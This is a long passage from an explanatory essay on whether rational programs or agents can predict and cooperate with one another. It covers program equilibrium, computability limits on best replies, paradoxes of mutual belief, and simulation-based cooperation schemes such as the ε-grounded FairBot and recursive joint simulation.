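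The same diagonal argument works without computers. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that people can choose to be "constrained maximisers", who cooperate only with their own kind, or "straightforward maximisers", who always defect, and that others can see which they are. In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) asks where the other dispositions are. A player can respond to two dispositions in four ways, cooperating or defecting with each, so there should be at least four dispositions. But there are sixteen ways of responding to four dispositions, and 65,536 ways of responding to sixteen, so the list is never complete.

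No list of strategies can include the rule "against each strategy, do the opposite of what that strategy does against itself", because the rule would then have to do the opposite of what it does against itself. So there can be no game in which players see each other's strategies completely and may respond in any way they like. Restricting the players to programs avoids the contradiction, because the missing rule, written as a program, never gives an answer when it meets its own copy.

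Wärneryd's own solution is to let players see only whether their opponent is "nice". Each strategy consists of two moves, one for nice opponents and one for everyone else, and it counts as nice if its move against nice opponents is to cooperate. The strategy "cooperate with nice opponents, defect against the rest" is nice, so two players who use it get 2 each. Anyone who switches to a strategy that isn't nice faces defection and gets at most 1. The players can therefore cooperate without recognising copies of themselves or predicting each other in every situation. They need much less information than Seer was supposed to provide, but something still has to reveal truthfully whether each player is nice.

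### A predictable opponent with no best reply

In a repeated game, a program can be entirely predictable even though no program can play a best reply to it. The same two players meet in every round of such a game, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from the moves so far.

Much of the earlier work on such games modelled the players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, point out that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but no automaton may be able to find it. A Turing machine can always find it. However, the problem is worse when the players themselves are Turing machines, because in a large class of repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best reply that is also a program.

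Such a program acts as an examiner. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) bases its examiner on a question about numbered programs: if program n stops when run on the number n, is its output 0 or something else? In a simplified version, the other player answers this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, at fixed rounds with long gaps between them, by playing C for "0" or D for "something else". The examiner doesn't have the answers in advance, but it runs all the numbered programs a little further each round. If one of them stops and shows that an earlier answer was wrong, the examiner defects for ever. If a program never stops, either answer is accepted.

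Some infinite list of answers contains no mistakes, so a best reply exists, but no program can produce such a list. Suppose a program E could. Then someone could write a program that takes a number n, runs E on question n, and outputs 0 if E answers "something else" and 1 if E answers "0". This program is a version of Contrarian. It has a number of its own, and E answers the question about that number wrongly.

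The other player can read the examiner's code and run it to predict its next move, but still can't plan an unbroken run of correct answers. Dargaj and Simonsen show that, if players care about their long-run average payoff, a game allows programs like the examiner exactly when some player can earn more than the opponent could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can hold A to 1 by defecting, but A could earn as much as 3. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who foresees the other's move can always win, so predicting one round at a time is enough.

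How much this limit hurts a player also depends on how the players value the future. Nachbar and Zame assume that later rounds count for less. A program could then store a table of correct answers to the first million questions, and its first mistake would come so late that it would hardly matter. If players care about their long-run average payoff instead, no finite table helps. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a result by Fortnow and Whang that some fast strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no computable reply that is even approximately best.

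Acausal traders have an easier problem because they choose only once. Against any fixed program of B's, A's payoff can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so at least one program gets A the highest achievable payoff and is therefore a best reply. But A has no general method for finding such a program. Limits on running time don't remove this kind of difficulty. In repeated games between programs with restricted running time, *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* finds that computing the best reply to a strategy is much harder than computing the strategy itself.

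### Rational play on limited ground

All these results allow a very wide range of opponents. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, considers a narrower range. Two players each use an algorithm, and the algorithms are common knowledge. If the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is rational, a player can act rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by switching alone. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs a different algorithm.

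This is encouraging for players who know which domain they are in, but A and B have never met, so each has to guess. A might prepare for one class of opponents and B for another. Each could then fall outside the class the other prepared for, even though both are rational within their own domains.

### From every opponent to this one

The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* makes the sceptic's case in general form. A rational agent is asked whether some program halts and must choose YES or NO, with a higher payoff for the correct answer. A rational agent always takes the better option, so it would always answer correctly and so solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so every program that implements a decision theory must choose wrongly in some situations.

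This argument is sound as a claim about all situations, if "rational" means picking the option that is in fact best. But it doesn't follow that two particular agents cannot predict each other. The sceptic would have to show that A gets B wrong or B gets A wrong, and Turing's proof does not show this for an arbitrary pair. Contrarian is a different program for each predictor, and B will usually be neither Contrarian nor anything like it.

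Howard gives a counterexample to the inference. With a small change to CliqueBot, one can write two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. Each cooperates with the other and defects against everyone else, including its own copies. Each program's rule for the other is correct, and neither has to run the other to apply it. P and Q needn't be very similar either, so they resemble civilisations with different values more closely than CliqueBot does. But their programmers must have coordinated in advance, which A and B cannot do.

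Traders also have different motives from Holmes, who needs Moriarty to be wrong about him. If B's result depends on what A can establish about B, then B does better as a program that A can read easily, since two readable cooperators get 2 each and two unreadable programs will probably get 1 each. B would do better still if A wrongly expected it to cooperate, because B would then get 3. So A has to watch for deception, but B has little to gain from simply being unpredictable.

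Prediction becomes easier as the class of opponents narrows. If every program in the class stops within a known time, A can run any of them and see what it does. Howard imagines programs that simulate an opponent for N steps, copy its move if it has stopped by then, and defect otherwise. However complicated a program is, some larger N is enough to forecast it, but there is "no godlike program" that can forecast all the others. A slower program whose opponent always forecasts it correctly and copies its move is in Newcomb's problem and does best to cooperate.

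A program that predicts its opponent by running it to the end must take at least as long as the opponent does, so two programs cannot both predict each other this way unless the simulation has some way to stop early. *Will AI Trade? (2025)* finds something similar for agents with immense and growing computing power who always use all of it. They reach a stable equilibrium if one is slightly more powerful than the other. In some games they can fail to reach any if their power is exactly equal, so the similarity that made superrational cooperation possible can be a handicap for players who try to outcompute each other.

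Many replies on the forums accept the theorem and lower the standard. They argue that any workable decision procedure has to avoid infinite loops, and that nobody should expect it to be optimal except in fairly easy cases. The post ends by asking what sort of program a rational agent would choose if it had to delegate its decision to one, which is the question players face in a program game. A commenter recommends considering only "limit computable" agents, an idea from Jan Leike's doctoral thesis. Such an agent may revise its answer, provided that it eventually settles on the right one. It can answer halting questions by guessing that a program will run for ever and changing the guess if the program stops. Limit computability may be a good ideal for agents to approximate, but a trader has to act at some point, and it has no way to know whether its latest guess is final.

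The objection holds only in that A cannot predict every possible partner correctly. A has to choose a policy before knowing who B is, and any always-halting program it chooses will misjudge some possible partners. It can protect itself by defecting whenever it can't establish that B will cooperate, but it will then miss some trades that both sides would have wanted. The number of missed trades doesn't follow from the theorem. It might be small if most of the likely partners want A to understand them, but whether they do depends on which civilisations exist and how they design their decision procedures.

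Turing's theorem also does not make any single prediction impossible. If B will make a move, one of the two programs "print C" and "print D" predicts it correctly. But A needs a reason to trust one program over the other. If that reason must be a proof, A faces the limits on what a formal system can prove, even when B is a single friendly program.

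## Is a theory of mutual rationality incomplete or contradictory?

Suppose A and B each rely only on what they can prove about the other. To work out what they will do, we need a theory of rational players who reason about each other's reasoning. Such a theory might be incomplete, so nobody can prove whether a rational player could make a certain move. It might also be contradictory, because it describes beliefs that no player could hold. Logicians and game theorists have found examples of both.

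### A move that the players cannot rule out

Ewerhart (1997), in *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, models players who reason in Peano Arithmetic. Each player rules out only the moves they can prove the opponent will avoid, and chooses a best reply to the rest. Gödel's coding lets Ewerhart write one sentence about each player, roughly "this player is rational and reasons from the matching sentence about the other". These two finite sentences replace the infinite list "each is rational, each assumes that the other is rational, and so on".

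One of Ewerhart's two examples is a game with these payoffs:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | Row gets 1, Column gets 1 | Row gets 1, Column gets 0 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | Row gets 1, Column gets 0 | Row gets 0, Column gets 1 |

The players are cautious, meaning they give some probability to every move they can't rule out and none to the others. Row gets 1 from Top whatever Column plays. Bottom gives Row 1 against Left but 0 against Right, so Row will play Bottom only after ruling out Right. Column does best by playing Left against Top and Right against Bottom.

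Informal reasoning about this game is circular. If Row is certain to avoid Bottom, Column will play Left. But then Bottom is as good as Top, so Row might play Bottom. And if Row might play Bottom, Column might play Right, so Row should avoid Bottom.

The circularity disappears once ruling out a move requires a proof. Suppose Row might play Bottom. Row must then have a proof that Column will avoid Right. Column avoids Right only if Column can prove that Row won't play Bottom and cannot prove that Row won't play Top. Row's proof would therefore show that some statement is unprovable. Everything is provable in an inconsistent system, so Row would also have a proof that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. In that case, Row could also prove that Column will avoid both moves, and Ewerhart's rule is then to treat both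 as possible, which leads Row to play Top. So Row never plays Bottom.

Column can use the same argument to rule out Bottom. If arithmetic is consistent, Column can't also rule out Top, which is always a best reply for Row, so Column plays Left. "Column will not play Right" is therefore true exactly when arithmetic is consistent, and although it is true, the players cannot prove it. Ewerhart finds the same kind of undecidable statement in a short centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue.

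The incompleteness does no harm here. The players end up at Top and Left, and if Row could prove that Column will avoid Right, the circular reasoning would start again. Ewerhart also shows that for any finite game of this kind, an outsider who relies on the consistency of arithmetic can work out mechanically which moves are possible and which of them the players can rule out. Giving the players stronger axioms would not remove the problem, because the same question would arise about the consistency of the stronger system.

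Ewerhart's remedy is to give each player a private model of the opponent, which need not match what the opponent really assumes. This is realistic for A and B, but it no longer guarantees that their models of each other are accurate, and trade requires those models to be at least roughly accurate.

A game's description can also introduce incompleteness. For example, one payoff might be 3 if a certain program ever stops and 0 if it doesn't. The game has only a few outcomes, but solving it may require settling a question the axioms leave open. Logicians have shown that axiomatic theories of games contain finite games whose equilibria nobody can prove to be computable. A player with no opponent could face this difficulty too, so we learn little from it about mutual reasoning.

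### When two equilibria fit the same premises

Mutual prediction can itself produce undecidability. In *Undecidability arising from Prediction/Decision Making in an Interdependent Situation*, Hu and Kaneko (2014) study a player who accepts only moves that are best against everything the opponent might decide. The player predicts the opponent's decisions by the same rule, which brings back the regress. Hu and Kaneko express this regress as a fixed point, much like common knowledge but within one player's mind.

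If a game has a single equilibrium, the player can prove whether each move is a possible decision. The game of forests and diamonds has one equilibrium, and both players conclude that they should defect. If a game has no equilibrium in definite moves, as in the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, the player can prove that no move is acceptable.

A theory of mutual rationality can be incomplete when a game has several equilibria and the players can fail by aiming at different ones. Suppose a couple want to meet but prefer different places. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the first place, 1 and 2 if both go to the second, and nothing if they miss each other. Hu and Kaneko prove that neither partner can show that going to the first place is a possible decision, or that it isn't. This is because the premises fit both equilibria equally well.

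This result has the same form as Gödel's, but Hu and Kaneko trace it to the players' payoffs, because the same self-referring rule gives definite answers in other games. Communication, which A and B lack, would solve the problem, although a player may not realise that there is one.

The simplest program game also meets their condition. If each player chooses between CliqueBot and a program that always defects, both matching pairs are equilibria, but a pair with one of each is not, because the player with the defector would gain by switching to CliqueBot. So Hu and Kaneko's rule alone doesn't lead the players to CliqueBot, even though both prefer that outcome. Adding the rule "choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone" would settle this case but wouldn't help the couple.

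### Ann, Bob and the missing belief

The theory can also describe a belief that nobody could hold. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, define an assumption as a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the player's other beliefs. They then consider this situation:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

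Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. She thinks that what Bob assumes is precisely that she believes this. In her view his assumption is therefore right, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
- Suppose she doesn't. Then, in her view, Bob assumes something false about her, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot have the belief in question.

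This version relies on Ann's view of her own beliefs, but the formal proof doesn't. In the proof's model, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states. Each of Ann's states comes with a list of the states of Bob that she considers possible, and each of Bob's comes with a list of Ann's. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state on her list. She assumes it if her list contains *all* the states in which it is true and no others.

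A state of Ann's is invisible if it is missing from the list of every Bob she considers possible. Suppose that Ann, in some state, believes that Bob assumes she is in an invisible state. Every Bob she considers possible then lists all the invisible states and nothing else. If her state is invisible, those Bobs list it, so it isn't invisible. If it isn't, at least one of those Bobs lists it, but he lists only invisible states, so it is invisible.

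Brandenburger and Keisler prove a limit on models that aim to include every possible belief. A model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player has a state in which they assume it. They prove that no model is complete for a language that can talk about the players' lists using "and", "not", "every" and "some". Every model has a hole, a statement that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes. There is always a hole among six simple statements, which include "Bob considers everything possible" and "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

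A count like the one for Wärneryd's dispositions makes the result less surprising. If Ann has two states, they make three non-empty lists, so Bob needs three states, which means Ann needs seven, and so on. Counting alone doesn't prove the theorem, because a model with infinitely many states can have as many states as the language has statements, but the argument about invisible states shows that even such a model has a hole.

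*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) shows that this is a two-person form of the diagonal argument behind Gödel's first theorem and the halting problem. If the players could assume every statement, then every way of turning one statement into another would have a fixed point, a statement that is true exactly when its transformed version is. Negation has no fixed point, because no statement is true exactly when it is false, so the players cannot assume every statement.

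Removing "not" from the language therefore removes the contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but without "not". The players in these models can think "Ann's state is on the list of some Bob she considers possible", but they cannot express the opposite. Complete models also exist if players only have to believe each statement, not assume it, or if only one of the two players needs a full range of assumptions.

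Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) report that modern accounts of how rational players repeatedly discard bad strategies assume a complete model, which contains all possible beliefs or, in practice, all beliefs of some restricted kind. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) show in *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"* that even with this restriction, a complete model may, under certain conditions, have no state in which the players are rational and commonly assume that they are.

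A and B don't need every possible belief to trade. "B will cooperate if I do" is an ordinary belief, and two agents who each cooperate when they expect the other to cooperate don't need the negation that makes Contrarian troublesome. But A can't expect to have a complete list of the minds it might be dealing with.

### Type spaces

Economists usually model beliefs about beliefs with type spaces, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. Type spaces compactly describe what Ann believes about Bob's beliefs, what she believes about his beliefs about hers, and so on (Siniscalchi 2007, *Epistemic Game Theory*). A type is a player's possible state of mind, including the probabilities the player assigns to the other player's types.

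Suppose A and B can each be hopeful or wary. A hopeful A is 90 per cent sure that B is hopeful, and a hopeful B is 80 per cent sure that A is. A hopeful A is then at least 90 per cent sure that B is at least 80 per cent sure that A is hopeful. A small table of these numbers, together with those for the wary types, determines the players' beliefs at every level.

Two types per player leave out most possible states of mind. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built a universal type space, which starts with the basic facts, adds every probability the players might give to them, then every belief about those beliefs, and so on. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Ann and Bob, because the universal space leaves out some beliefs that a richer language could express. According to Brandenburger and Keisler, all such constructions depend on technical conditions that restrict what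 the players' beliefs can be about. They also cite a proof that no universal space exists for models of knowledge, as opposed to probability.

A type space also has to be common knowledge. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that "A knows that B knows" makes sense only if A knows what information B could have. That is a reasonable assumption for two oil companies that each take one soil sample from the same land, if both know from published experiments what the samples might show. Harsanyi's method supplies a commonly known model even without such a shared starting point. But it doesn't supply the probabilities the players held before they learned anything, so A and B would have no obvious reason to start from the same ones.

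### The paradox of the knower

In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox that needs only one agent, A. It concerns the sentence "A does not know this sentence". If A knows the sentence, then it is true, because whatever A knows is true, and so A doesn't know it. This contradiction shows that A doesn't know the sentence, which makes the sentence true. But we have just proved the sentence from obvious principles. If A knows whatever it can prove from those principles, then A also knows the sentence, which is again a contradiction.

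Replacing "know" with "can prove" gives Gödel's sentence, which leads to no contradiction. Arithmetic can't prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true, so the second half of the argument can't begin. The paradox of the knower arises for an agent that can refer to its own sentences, accepts that whatever it knows is true, and knows everything it can prove. A program can easily meet the first condition, because Howard's method lets it write out its own text.

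Most logicians and game theorists avoid the paradox by treating "A knows that" as an operator, which applies to a statement, as "not" does, and cannot quote one. In the earlier example with six states, the agents knew sets of states, not sentences. The paradox would need a set E of exactly the states in which A doesn't know E. If A knew E in some state, that state would be in E, because whatever A knows is true, and so A would not know E there. A would therefore never know E, and E would contain every state. But A always knows a set that contains every state, so E cannot exist. This approach is consistent, but its agents cannot consider sentences that real programs can write down.

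In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach argues that this is unacceptable when modelling humanlike agents. The paper shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief break down once they allow self-referring sentences, because they then imply Löb's theorem: if a system proves "if p is provable then p", it proves p. An agent that accepts "if I know p, then p" for every p would therefore know everything, including falsehoods. Common knowledge already involves self-reference, as Ahrenbach also argues, but its fixed point contains no negation and causes no trouble in ordinary models.

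The proposed alternatives drop introspection, the principle that agents who believe something also believe that they believe it. They keep the principle that knowledge is true and require an agent to have some reason to think its beliefs might be knowledge. Dropping introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but not the paradox of the knower, which doesn't use introspection. Ahrenbach's logics keep both principles that the paradox does use, so they too become inconsistent if someone adds the sentence "A does not know this sentence".

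Giving up introspection wouldn't help Ann either. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares her predicament with G. E. Moore's sentence "it is raining but I don't believe it". The proof that nobody can believe Moore's sentence assumes both that people's beliefs are consistent and that people believe that they have those beliefs (introspection), while the proof that Ann cannot believe what she would have to believe about Bob assumes only consistency.

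A better option for an agent that reads and writes proofs is to give up the general principle that whatever it can prove is true. Ahrenbach mentions that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents "modest". A modest agent trusts each conclusion it has proved but doesn't assert in advance that all its conclusions will be right. It can use self-reference safely, but it can't fully vouch for its own reasoning, or for that of a partner who reasons the same way.

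### Conclusions and assumptions

Dekel and Gul think many supposed paradoxes of rationality come from the simpler mistake of assuming that a conclusion about what players will do still holds when a player considers doing something else. They side with the causal decision theorist on the Prisoner's Dilemma, arguing that the players' moves match only because both defect, so a player who considers cooperating can't expect the other to cooperate too. They apply the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where they say we would take both boxes, so a reliable predictor will have left the opaque one empty.

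Their clearest example comes from the economist Giacomo Bonanno. An agent must either take $100 or refuse it and get nothing. We assume that the agent is rational and conclude that it won't refuse. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent refuses, it gets $1,000" is true. But then a rational agent would not take the $100 either, which leaves it with no options. The mistake is to keep assuming that the agent is rational while working out what would happen if it made the irrational choice. Dekel and Gul would instead use rationality to test a proposed choice, holding fixed everything the agent cannot change.

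Dekel and Gul find the same error in an argument about games in which players take turns to stop or continue. Reasoning backwards from the last turn suggests that the first player should stop at once. But to predict what the second player would do if the first continued, this argument assumes that the second would still be certain of the first player's rationality. They acknowledge that game theorists disagree about what should replace this assumption.

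Their answer is a good reply to Rapoport's argument for cooperation if the agent cannot change the other player's move. Hofstadter and the defenders of updateless decision theory would dispute that condition. In a program game, the rules let my choice of program affect the other player's move, so I am not confusing a conclusion with an assumption when I expect it to. Their answer also doesn't address the paradox of the knower or the Ann and Bob paradox, in which nobody considers a different action, and they don't claim that it removes every inconsistency.

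## Can agents simulate each other without looping forever?

In a program game, A can reward cooperation by running B's program and copying its move. A program that does only this, which we can call Mirror, works well against an opponent that chooses its move without simulating other programs. But two Mirrors fall into the simulation loop, because each run must finish the simulation inside it before it can return a move, so none ever does.

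### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra line. The new program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise does what Mirror does. Oesterheld calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot.

If ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program, each run has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating without starting another. The chance that the chain goes on past ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the chance that it goes past fifty is about half a per cent. The chance that it goes on for ever is zero, and its average length is 1/ε, or ten runs, counting the real one. The last run in the chain cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both players cooperate every time.

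Now suppose B submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q when it faces A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the game of forests and diamonds, B starts from 1 point, gains 2 if A cooperates and loses 1 if B itself does. B's average payoff is therefore

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, B's expected payoff is 1.2 + 0.8q, which rises from 1.2 if B always defects (q = 0) to 2 if B always cooperates (q = 1). Full cooperation is B's best reply whenever ε is below one half, so two such programs form a program equilibrium. Above one half, A cooperates unconditionally so often that B does better by defecting. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the limit is two-thirds because a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points instead of 2.

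A and B have no way to agree on a value of ε, but they don't have to choose the same one. One of them can even choose zero, which is Mirror, provided the other doesn't. The program responds only to what its opponent does, so the differences in wording that make two CliqueBots defect against each other don't matter. Oesterheld shows that it even cooperates with programs that look for a proof of their opponent's cooperation.

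The idea resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The grounded program does this within a single game, with the innermost simulation as its first round. Oesterheld converts other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, and the programs keep the strategies' properties, including their weaknesses. For example, both tit for tat and the grounded program lose slightly to a player who always defects. The grounded program cooperates with such a player one time in ten, so it averages 0.9 while the defector averages 1.2.

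It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3. In *49*, a podcast episode with Oesterheld as guest, Filan (2026) called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that such an opponent may be a test. Its programmer might have picked it at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first will then do badly against the second. Filan objected that most things an agent meets are no more strategic than a water bottle, and that it would be odd to cooperate with them in case they were testing you. Oesterheld agreed that it would be desirable to have a robust program that exploits pure cooperators and still cooperates with itself, but thought it would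 be hard to build.

Lowering ε makes the program less exploitable but slower. At ε = 0.01, it needs a hundred runs on average. Nearly all of these runs only pass the same move up the chain, and Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could detect and skip this repetition. An opponent that never halts is a worse problem, because the grounded program will usually fail to halt too. The rules of the game have to exclude such opponents or count not halting as a move.

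### Three or more players

With three players, the same program usually runs forever. A run that doesn't cooperate at once now has two opponents to simulate, so with ε = 0.1 each run starts 1.8 others on average. The average number of new runs then grows to 3.24 at the next level and 5.8 at the one after. Let h be the probability that the whole process ends. A run ends if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations end, so h = 0.1 + 0.9h², which has the solutions 1 and 1/9. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that h is at most 1/9, so the process runs forever at least eight times in nine.

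Simulating one opponent, picked at random, is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone can respond to any defection by defecting. This method fails when the punisher needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish only by moving 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for a defection further down the chain of simulations.

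In their solution, each program sets its simulation depth before it simulates anyone. It receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. With ε = 0.1 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the count is two. The program then runs every program, itself included, on the same sequence with the first two numbers removed, and again with only the first removed. The simulated programs count zero and one in these runs, so each has fewer levels left to simulate and the process must end. Nothing in a shortened sequence shows that numbers are missing, so a program can't detect that it is being simulated. The two runs give the original program a history of two earlier rounds, which shows who defected first.

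These programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their average running time is infinite, because the number of runs multiplies at every level and very deep chains, though rare, take enormously long to run. Most of the runs are repeats, so if the programs store each result and look it up when they need it again, the average becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

### What simulation can sustain

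Which outcomes such programs can support depends on whether they all receive the same random sequence. If they do, they all notice a defection together. For small enough ε, they can then sustain any payoffs that meet two conditions: the payoffs must be averages of the game's possible outcomes, and each player must get more than the others could hold that player to. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. In the game of forests and diamonds, each side can hold the other to 1, so an even trade at 2 each qualifies. So does a lopsided one in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives A 2.4 and B 1.2. (How the players would settle on one of these is a separate problem.)

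A and B share no random source. They could both use the digits of π instead, but a program that detected the start of the sequence could identify the real game and defect there without any simulation revealing it.

With separate sequences, each player notices a defection independently of the others, which can make punishment fail. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each, while a lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. With a shared sequence, the two victims hire lawyers together, and this threat sustains the equal split. With separate sequences, the first pirate can defect three-quarters of the time so that each of the others notices with probability at most three-quarters. Both then hire lawyers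 at most nine times in sixteen, and the defector averages at least 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

More generally, leaving aside borderline cases, these programs can sustain a set of payoffs without shared randomness when the players can reach those payoffs by choosing independently and can punish deviation. The punishments must make it unprofitable for a player to deviate with any probability q when each of the others independently notices with probability q.

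The forests and diamonds example passes this test. A gets 1 if it grows its own forest, plus 2 if B grows forests for it, and neither amount depends on the other. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games with additive payoffs like these, separate sequences can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by independent choices, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Only how often each side cooperates matters here, so the lopsided trade is as sustainable as before, and A and B lose nothing by lacking a common coin.

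Other simulation-based programs can do better in some games by taking more than one sample. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Player 2 keeps everything with probability q, and player 1 simulates player 2 once, sending the money only if the simulation returns the $4. Player 2 earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars on average, which peaks at $2.25 when q = 1/4, so player 2 does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If player 1 simulates twice and sends the money only when both simulations return the $4, player 2's average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. The simulations don't loop, because player 2's program can return the money without simulating anyone.

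Even so, Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying on simulation alone can sustain the pirates' equal split without shared randomness, although programs that compare source code, like CliqueBot, can. It is still not known exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in general.

### Watching the same simulation

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, replace the separate simulations with a device that shows both players a simulation of their own encounter before they move. If only the real players can use the device, seeing a simulation tells them that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The device therefore has to be available to the simulated players as well, and to the players they watch. Each request fails with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, so that the chain of simulations ends.

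An agent that has watched thirty nested encounters should put the chance that it is real at 1 per cent. Suppose everyone follows the rule "cooperate unless some simulation shows a defection". An agent that breaks the rule by defecting gets 3 if it is real. In the other 99 per cent of cases it is simulated, and the real players will see the defection, defect themselves and get 1 each. The average payoff from defecting is therefore 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

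Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The innermost simulation is the first round and reality is the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies here too, for any number of players, so the unfair equilibria are also possible.

Nested simulation shares a familiar difficulty with repeated games that have a known last round. If the device can run at most a hundred nested simulations, agents who have watched a hundred know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have watched ninety-nine know that anyone above them will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost pair. So agents can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the number of simulations has no limit or they are uncertain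 what the limit is.

Unlike superrationality, this reason for cooperating should satisfy a causal decision theorist, because an agent that may be in a simulation can causally affect the real players who are watching it. The argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens in the real world even if it is simulated, and that it cannot tell whether it is simulated. The second assumption is easy to meet for simple programs. In one example, two donors each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of earlier simulated donations and prints an amount. Such a program has no way to learn whether its output will move any money. The assumption is harder to meet for agents that interact more with their surroundings. Kovarik and colleagues point out that simulating a program with access to an online bank account would require a convincing replica of the bank. Simulating a civilisation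 with telescopes would presumably require replicating much more.

The device also links the players causally. A and B have no such link, so each would have to run its own simulations. Cooper's programs with a shared sequence are roughly a version of the device without a central machine.

### Can two equals each contain the other?

All this assumes that A and B can simulate each other. If A's computer holds a complete model of B's world, and B's world includes a computer with a complete model of A's world, then A's computer holds a model of itself and much else. That seems to require more space than the computer has.

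Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, criticises an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which artificial intelligences that control separate universes trade by simulating one another. Heinen argues that neither perfect nor imperfect simulation can support acausal trade. A perfect simulation is just like a real universe, and real universes cannot communicate, so the host cannot observe its simulation and therefore cannot trade. An imperfect simulation drifts out of step with the original, and nobody can detect the drift without access to the other universe. Simple minds would also lag behind when simulating complex ones. To prevent this, all the traders would have to respect a common ceiling on complexity, which they could only agree on by already trading acausally.

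The argument about perfect simulations seems to me to fail at its second step.

Alexander assumes that universes cannot communicate because they are causally separate. A simulation on A's own computer isn't separate from A, however exact it is, and A can read its memory as it can any other memory on the machine. Heinen adds that what the host sees would change what it goes on to do. A's behaviour should change, since A watches B in order to decide what to do. But an accurate simulation of A must then include A watching B, which brings back the problem of simulations nested inside simulations.

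Heinen is right that errors accumulate, but traders only have to predict a decision, not keep two universes in step, and errors in that prediction reduce cooperation gradually. Suppose A's grounded program, with ε = 0.1, misreads the simulated move 5 per cent of the time. B still does best by always cooperating, as it would at any error rate below about 22 per cent. When both players use the program, though, errors pass up the chain of simulations, so each cooperates only 76 per cent of the time and averages 1.76 points instead of 2. With 1 per cent errors, each cooperates 92 per cent of the time. A complex civilisation that wants to trade can also delegate the decision to a program simple enough for others to run, so the traders don't need a common limit on complexity.

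The problem of the box inside the box needs a different answer, which the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem provided in the 1930s. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text and some further input, the theorem guarantees a program that does exactly what the procedure would do if given that program's own text and the same input. A programmer can therefore always write a program that uses its own complete text. Howard's program that prints itself is a simple case.

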